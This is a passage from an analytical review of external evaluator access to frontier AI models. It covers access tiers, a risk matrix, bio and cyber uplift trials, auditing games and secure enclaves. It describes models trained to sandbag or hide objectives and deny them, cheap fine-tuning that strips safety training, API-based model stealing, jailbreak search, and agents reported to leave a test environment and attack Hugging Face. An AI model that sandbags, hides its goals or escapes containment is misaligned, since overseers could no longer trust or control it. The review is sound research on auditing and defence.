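| Time | At least 20 working days | No change | More than 20 working days |
| Suited to | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
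| Main benefit | Finds obvious weaknesses | Finds hidden abilities, tests safeguards harder | Probably the most accurate assessment |
| Main risk | Misuse of a model without safeguards | Leaks of design details and ways round the safeguards | Reverse-engineering, leaks of safety methods |

By this standard, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet AL1, whatever other access they received. The time requirement is the scale's most useful feature, because an announcement can describe both four days and four weeks as "pre-deployment access to the model."

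The levels also obscure some of a developer's choices. If a developer gave white-box access with almost no documentation, the pair of labels would not show which of the two was missing. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may mix levels, and suggest that richer information or deeper model access could partly make up for a short evaluation, but they doubt that one aspect can fully replace another. For example, a planted backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off) may be very hard to find from a model's outputs, even for a tester who has the complete training data.

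Goyal and colleagues tested a similar question by experiment. They varied how far a simulated auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. The experts' view that deeper access improves audits therefore seems right for some audits and overstated for others. In the latter, a developer that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead.

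Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies because ordinary technical and legal safeguards can handle the risks. That is plausible given how other industries deal with inspectors, but few AI developers had tried these safeguards at this depth of access.

### The access–risk matrix

Unlike most of these studies, which started from what evaluators need, the work by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, started from what could go wrong. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on three online workshops that RUSI held between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy staff, some from the leading developers. The workshops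 covered the nature of the risks, how they relate to kinds of access, and possible remedies. Participants commented on drafts between sessions and, with other specialists, reviewed the paper before publication.

The result is a grid with eight rows, each a kind of access, although the paper counts six kinds in one place and seven in another. Three rows cover querying the model, reading its internals, and altering them. The other five cover access to its configuration, training data, evaluation results, connected tools, and the computers it runs on. The columns are seven security risks, plus "weaponisation" as a possible outcome of the others.

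Each applicable cell is rated high, medium or low. High means this kind of access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps noticeably but is not the main route, and low means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings describe how much an attack depends on the access, so even a very rare attack can be rated high.

The contrast is clearest between a tester who can only query the model and one who can alter its internals.

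| Risk | Meaning | Querying | Altering internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | High |
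| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information leaks by mistake | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An attacker uses a tester's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the agreed period and someone exploits it | Medium | High |

Query access rates high for jailbreaks because an attacker can use queries to study what the model refuses and find a wording that it accepts. Theft is also possible through distillation, which means training another model on a large collection of the first one's answers. Manipulation does not apply because prompts cannot change the weights. Answers also reveal more about what a model can do than about how its developer built it.

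A tester who can alter a model's internals can remove its safeguards through further training instead of having to get around them. The tester could also plant a backdoor. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, a change to the weights affects everyone who later uses that copy of the model. Ongoing access is also riskier here, since an intruder could keep making changes. Even honest testers can do damage if an experiment makes the model behave in unexpected ways.

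Deeper access does not always get a higher risk rating. Reading the internals rates high for theft, because it can expose the weights, but only medium for jailbreaks, one step below querying. A tester with read access can usually send queries too, so the lower rating doesn't make that tester safer. A developer judging a whole access tier has to combine every row that applies to it.

Hurel and colleagues conclude from the grid that no kind of access is free of risk, so even black-box testers need security rules. Altering internals is the most dangerous, with four high ratings and three medium ones, while querying has one high rating. Querying and evaluation results carry the least risk overall, though an attacker can still learn from evaluation results which weaknesses the developer knows about.

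They also conclude that stolen credentials and access left open (access persistence) increase the threats from every kind of access. The grid supports this slightly less than the text does, because it marks access persistence as not applicable in three of the eight rows. Stolen credentials matter in almost every row because a thief can do whatever the login's owner could. They are rated medium in six rows and high for the computers that run the model.

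### The recommended controls

For most of the risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. Developers are responsible for the technical ones and share nearly all the rest with evaluators. To guard against stolen credentials, they recommend hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. They also recommend that logins expire automatically and that someone look for dormant accounts, so that access isn't left open. To prevent theft, they suggest that evaluators work in environments that don't let them copy files out, that their sessions be logged, and that they be required to destroy their data afterwards. The contract should require evaluators who discover a dangerous ability to report it to the developer within a set number of hours, and it should protect good-faith research.

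Much of this is standard security practice and would hardly affect the quality of an audit, but some of the controls could. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review query patterns for signs of distillation, but an evaluator who sends thousands of prompts to get a statistically sound result may look like someone copying the model. Destroying the data makes it harder to recheck a disputed finding. Hurel and colleagues also recommend limiting how long evaluators can attack the safeguards, which is sensible only if they have enough time to do the work. It would be better to give evaluators their 20 days and then make sure their logins stop working.

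The list surprisingly has no entry for model manipulation, the risk that most clearly separates altering a model's internals from querying it. The nearest control is sandboxed fine-tuning, which appears under jailbreaks. Sandboxing would probably deal with much of the problem, since an altered model harms customers only if it reaches them. A developer can let a tester change an isolated copy and delete it afterwards. The copy would still need protection from theft while it exists, especially if the tester has removed its safeguards.

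### How much weight the ratings can bear

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them as evidence comes in. The ratings are judgements informed by research and public incidents. Nobody has yet compared them with how often each attack happens, so they can't be used as the probabilities in the formula for expected harm. A developer also can't use the grid to tell whether ten auditors with fine-tuning access are more dangerous than 10,000 academics with query access, because it doesn't account for how many people a tier admits. The grid also doesn't show how closely the 39 experts agreed on each rating.

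The paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Only one of the real incidents it cites, the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, involved researchers with special access from a developer, and they had been given the weights. The others include a criminal who used an ordinary Anthropic product, a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, and hackers who took login tokens from a sales chatbot. None of the examples is a break-in through an evaluator of a closed model. Such break-ins may be rare, few evaluators may have had deep enough access to be worth attacking, or victims may have kept quiet.

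Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. It opposes blanket restrictions and argues that good security makes wider access possible, so its conclusions don't read like an excuse for keeping auditors out. The funding is more likely to have affected which questions the workshops covered. The grid lists the risks to a developer of granting access but has no column for the risks to the public when a developer refuses it.

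The grid leaves out two things that matter for access tiers. First, it covers access by evaluation companies and independent researchers but not by governments, whose testers have examined safety filters in unusual detail. The UK's institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Second, the grid covers only what people do, through malice or by mistake. Hurel and colleagues mention that a model may itself misbehave, but they set that aside. The grid therefore doesn't cover cases like the one two months after the paper appeared, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

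## Experiments on how much a model helps people do harm

Researchers use uplift trials to measure a model's uplift, which is the most that an access tier can take away from an attacker. Expert ratings of how an attack might happen do not show this. In the standard design, researchers randomly give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in skill or motivation, differences that could otherwise look like an effect of the model. The people who score the work should not know which group produced it.

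Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes such as harmless laboratory work, written plans and exam questions. The choice of substitute greatly affects the results, because models have so far helped people much more with written work than with laboratory work.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one often used in gene therapy.

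Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what most people would have expected.

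The secondary results tend to favour the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But that comparison leaves out the dropouts and uses a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. Hong and colleagues also compared several tasks, so one of the differences could have reached significance by chance.

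The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing the data, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but a small disadvantage is also possible.

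The trial was too small to give a firm answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but only weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

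The small effect surprised people because the models had done so well in tests. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, novices struggled to get that knowledge out of the models or to notice when an answer was wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text.

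In Hong and colleagues' study, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. By contrast, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AISI laboratory studies in which novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to do so. Hong and colleagues' result deserves more weight because the AISI report gives no figures for these studies. Participants in the AISI studies who were already doing well may also have had more to ask about. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had too few participants for a significant result, but it identified several points in the exchange between user and model where controls might block harmful use and still allow beneficial use.

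Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so their trial cannot show whether a novice could do the whole job alone. It could also have missed some uplift, since a model might help with buying and setting up equipment.

### Larger gains on written work

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Access to models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times the original rate. The paper's headline claim that novices became 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio. Assignment was not always random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

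Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one of these, a virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without models 5.1%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices contributed little on such tasks.

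The models made no clear difference on one task. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding the right source, which a trained virologist needs less help with. The evidence for this is weak, though, because some models refused to answer and the instructions lacked a required section.

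AISI found a similarly large effect when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with access to models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Planning an attack is a harder test than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model before its release. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as "material" only if a score rose significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people planned with the model from the start and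 when they used it to revise a plan they had written without it.

Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. But experts rated 19% of the model's assistance in biology, and 69% in chemistry, as at least equal to an expert's teaching. A model can evidently explain things as well as an expert without making a novice's plan much better. The standard is also strict, so "no material uplift" doesn't rule out some help.

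### Trained scientists and security testers

Academics who ask for a less restricted model are usually not novices, and there is less evidence about people with their expertise than about novices. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students planned biological threats on paper. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

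Much of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

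The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten who used the older Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average had been below 1.8. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 failures across five attempts, so the biologists don't seem to have added much to what the model could write by itself.

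The June card for Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which teams had to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Anthropic paired each of six PhD-level biologists with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for the September card on Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

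Neither exercise had a group without the model, so the time saved is an estimate. The generalists may also have done well because the task needed less specialist knowledge than it seemed to. If the result holds up, an applicant's training would be a poor guide for vetting, because a biologist admitted for work on one subject would gain much of a specialist's ability in neighbouring subjects. The same result is a good argument for admitting academics, who want a model that lets them do two months of crop protection work in two days.

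It is unclear whether expertise increases or decreases uplift. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. I would not pick a side based on these reports, because a novice has more to learn from the model but a scientist can do more with each answer.

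Scientists also start much closer to a working result, so even a little help from a model could matter more to them. None of these trials tested trained scientists in a laboratory, where that help would matter most.

Controlled trials with people are also scarce in cybersecurity. *Beyond Automation* (2026) matched 40 people in pairs by their penetration testing experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. The same agent also attacked the test network alone, with the same budget, and did not get into any internal machines. Deeper attacks therefore still needed a person, at least with that model. Nobody in the trial used Mythos or any other restricted-tier model.

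### What the trials mean for access tiers

A developer deciding whether to give academics Mythos or Fable needs to know what they could do with Mythos but not with Fable. Comparing a model with the internet does not show this. No published trial has compared the same people, or randomly assigned groups of similar people, under different access tiers of one model.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Version of the model |
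|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory tasks | Safety filters off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Problems at a computer | Safeguards on |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts | Attack plans | Pre-release, before added safeguards |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Written protocol | Safeguards removed for Mythos Preview |

Comparing rows doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards, because the people, tasks and models also differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with safeguards on than Hong and colleagues did with filters off, but that does not mean safeguards help attackers.

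Gupta and colleagues came closest to comparing tiers. After they found uplift for radiological weapons, the developer trained the model against it and updated the content filters. Retested by the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This suggests that safeguards can remove much of the uplift for non-experts, although a model below a threshold can still give some help.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. This does not fully support their more pessimistic conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. Participants who mentioned no difficulty may never have triggered a safeguard, and many of the questions probably looked like ordinary laboratory work, which filters are supposed to let through.

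AISI tested safeguards more directly and found jailbreaks for every system it tried. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But experts needed ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Strong safeguards may therefore reduce the number of people who get the uplift more than they reduce the uplift a successful attacker gets. In the formula for expected harm, they lower the chance that misuse goes unstopped and leave the harm per misuse about the same.

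Results for one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. In Anthropic's virus trials, biologists with the newer Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than an earlier group with Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6), but the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and groups of ten are too small to rank models this close together. Anthropic says it may skip these trials for future models that do not advance the frontier.

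Developers therefore set tiers partly on judgement. When Anthropic explained its changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards, it said the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The published trials do not support a claim that strong. In the trial of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, five non-expert teams used the model without safeguards to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it considers too dangerous to publish, or it may prefer to restrict the model before the evidence is conclusive. Either would be reasonable for a risk this severe, but outsiders can't check whether the limits on academic biologists are proportionate.

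A trial could narrow the gap by randomly assigning trained biologists to use Fable, Mythos or the internet alone for a harmless laboratory task. It would be expensive, but it might need fewer people than a trial with novices because more participants would finish. Scoring each step as well as the final result would also help, since Hong and colleagues saw the most consistent benefit in the intermediate steps. The trial would measure only what academics can do with a model. A developer would still have to estimate how many of them, or of the people who steal their accounts, would use it to cause harm.

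## Experiments on what deeper access lets auditors and attackers do

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. Other experiments give everyone the model and vary how much of it they can see or change. Researchers have run these experiments for auditors, who look for hidden flaws, and for attackers, who try to copy a model or strip its safeguards. Most auditing experiments use models with published weights, in which researchers planted a flaw so they would know the right answer.

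### The case against black-box audits

Many of these tests follow up the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) that prompting can prove a model has a failure but can't prove it has none. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

They give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model has probably not registered the user's politics, so it has nothing to pander to. (A better classifier might still succeed.)

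*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests expose less of the system and show how it behaves in practice. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since neither denies that some audits need deeper access. Experiments are needed to measure how much more an auditor finds with that access.

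### Knowledge that prompts do not reach

The clearest result in favour of deeper access concerns "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a small Llama 3 model from Meta, producing 65 versions that had lost varying amounts of their knowledge of dangerous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

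The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The unlearning method with the best trade-off between removing the knowledge and preserving other abilities lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a black-box auditor would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%.

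The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an unpublished prompt attack from AISI on 60 of them.

For a closed model that customers can't retrain, the 66% overstates what anyone could get out of it today. Che and colleagues regard it as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve, and developers should probably treat it the same way. It more directly indicates what a thief could do with stolen weights. Attacks on the model's internals improved forecasts only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when the researchers predicted the worst prompt attack from four other attacks. All 65 versions also came from one model with eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

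### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team limited to API access did not.

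That fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had shallow access. Access to the weights also came with access to the training data, so the outcome can't show which one mattered.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set auditors the harder problem of detecting models that sandbag, or hide what they can do during tests. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. A "blue team" of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models. After a trial game with simpler models, the blue team's access grew in stages.

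| | Trial game | Final game, phase 1 | Final game, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts and transcripts | Prompts, transcripts and activations | Further training of the models |
| Time | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Result | One of two sandbaggers caught, no false alarms | One of five models classified correctly | Two of five models classified correctly |

In phase 1, the blue team wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed a sandbagger. Guessing would have got two or three of the five models right. A probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) had correctly identified the sandbagger the team missed, but the team didn't trust it, partly because harmless habits such as double negatives had set off probes on other models. One of the honest models that looked suspicious was a small public model that the red team had padded to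 seem larger.

Training worked better, and the blue team restored the missed sandbagger's hidden ability by training the model on a single correct answer. Taylor and colleagues think the same method would have exposed the other sandbagger, but the team ran out of time to set it up for the type of task on which that model underperformed. Training also raised an honest model's score by ten points, so the team kept accusing it of sandbagging.

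Deeper access therefore helped, though less than might be expected from the permissions alone. Some of the improvement may also have come from the 160 hours' experience the blue team already had with the same models when phase 2 began.

### Games with AI auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench uses AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

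With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. One that was meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the models produced false reports of their own faults and the agent investigated them.

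Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained models to keep three kinds of secret, including a secret word and the user's gender. Black-box methods helped more than white-box methods on all three.

These results count against the view that white-box access always works better, but the black-box access in these studies went beyond what a normal chat product offers. The best tools in both studies let the auditor control parts of the conversation that such a product controls for its users. In AuditBench, the best tools also used a second model to write large numbers of prompts. A developer that gives auditors only the public chat product could truthfully call this black-box access while withholding the features that worked best.

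The white-box tools often found the right clue, but the agent failed to use it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool pointed to features related to the format of competition problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences, which is meant to make such clues easier to use. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that agents with this tool succeeded 12–15% of the time in one auditing game, four to five times the baselines, though most investigations still failed. The tool's sentences can also be false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and found that training the tool for longer made it worse at some auditing tasks.

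Access to training data may help auditors more than either kind of model access when someone has deliberately planted a narrow flaw. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances. None of five standard black-box techniques detected this unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. A model that reviewed samples of the training data could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it became less precise as they became rarer.

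### How much access, and to which parts

Goyal and colleagues' comparison of access, queries and computing power also shows where in a model the useful information lies. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For one task, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to tell lies from honest answers in four open models and scored each detector on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

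Detectors that had 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's layers scored 0.90. With access to the layer nearest the output, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01 on average. For this task, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit of access to the layers by sharing only that one.

The parts of a model an auditor needs depend on the task. For catching a developer that swaps answers, where access to internals was decisive, the layer nearest the input also helped. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), by contrast, studied small networks that make clinical predictions and found that seeing the weights added nothing measurable once an AI auditor could run calculations. Those networks had fewer than 40,000 weights, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions.

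The lie detectors also worked less well on types of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, they averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on new types. Deeper access made them worse on some of the new types. An auditor who validates a white-box tool on one type of deception could therefore be very confident and wrong about another.

### Planted flaws and real ones

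A planted flaw can be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. A planted flaw can also be harder to find, because Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, which left no written reasoning to reveal the underperformance. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its chain of thought, or might resist the auditors more effectively.

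How the researchers planted the flaw mattered at least as much as the auditor's tools. In AuditBench, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on models trained in the way that made flaws easiest to find to 22.2% on those trained in the hardest way. This gap was wider than the gap between plain chat and the best tool. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a flawed frontier model would resemble, so these success rates are not a good forecast of what a real audit would catch.

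The games are also easier than real audits because auditors are told that there is something to find. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. In about half of its attempts under two sets of instructions, it correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk, but under a third set it did so in only 8%. More than half the time under that third set, it invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged. Developers would soon stop listening to real auditors who reported problems in sound models this often.

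Some of these results should still apply to frontier models. Eight unlearning methods left knowledge in a small model that prompts can't reach, and the same probably happens in some frontier models. A clean black-box audit is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. The finding that white-box tools add little is less certain, because it depends on weak AI auditors and early tools, and both are improving quickly.

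### What attackers do with the same permissions

The output probabilities that safety researchers asked for in 2023 also help people copy a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary API access to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hints at the model's total size, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The last layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run a copy.

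OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive, but in 2026 Goyal and colleagues still listed reverse-engineering and copying among the risks of API access alone. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients might let attackers reverse-engineer internal parameters or even weights, though the research they cite for this dates from 2018 to 2024.

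The lie detector experiments suggest a more limited option, sharing only one layer with an auditor, but the auditor could still expose that layer for others to exploit. The layer nearest the output is next to the part of the model that Carlini and colleagues recovered, so a developer can't treat it as harmless to share.

Attackers can do more when they can fine-tune a model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the safety training from Meta's published model for less than $200. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities.

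Developers that offer fine-tuning on their own servers can screen customers' data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes how they run classifiers on the data before training and reject datasets with too much harmful content. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that hosted fine-tuning could still produce models that answered harmful requests in detail, and that newer models seemed more vulnerable. *TamperBench* (2026) counts dozens of proposed defences and still describes safeguards as fragile under this kind of tampering.

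Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable but has no safeguards. This is true when the weights are published, but a developer that hosts the fine-tuned copy can still filter its answers, monitor its use and delete it. Even so, the developer should assume that an access tier with fine-tuning has reduced safeguards, whatever its terms of use.

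Fine-tuning is thus the most revealing permission in the auditing experiments and also the most dangerous one to give an attacker. But auditors only need to retrain the model and study the result, which they can do on an isolated copy. Such a copy is of little use to attackers, who need to keep using the model after retraining it.

### Interfaces and secure rooms

Shevlane suggested an interface where the developer chooses which tools to run. Casper and colleagues go further with "de facto white-box" access, which would let auditors run any analysis they like without being able to copy the parameters. In one version, auditors first write and debug their tests on a mock model.

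How much could leak depends on what auditors ask for. A small sample of weights would reveal very little, while some measurements that look harmless could let a skilled person reconstruct many of the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which developers can object to a particular request and an outside party decides. If developers had the final say, they could block an embarrassing test by claiming it would cause a leak.

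Auditors can instead work in a clean room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site work is more flexible than access through an interface because auditors can change their plans without waiting for the developer to support a new kind of request. It also costs more and relies on auditors to keep secrets. Developers already take that risk with their own staff, who may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor because competitors try to hire them.

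The evidence for both proposals comes mainly from other industries and from reasoning about what could leak. In the experiments above, auditors had open models they could download, so the results provide little evidence about how much an auditor loses by working through an interface.

### Secure enclaves

Developers and auditors have tested secure enclaves on a commercial model. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it is running, which the developer and the auditor check. If the record matches what they agreed, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

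*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial that used only public material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and AISI supplied biology questions. Once both were in the enclave, the test took less than two hours.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The audit institute AVERI tested it on unpublished questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, which came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of questions. Google never saw the questions, so it could not train later models on them, and the testers never saw the model's weights.

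Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but the figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker Nvidia, and they report no measurement from the pilot. They found that the main bottleneck was the legal agreements and the review of each side's code.

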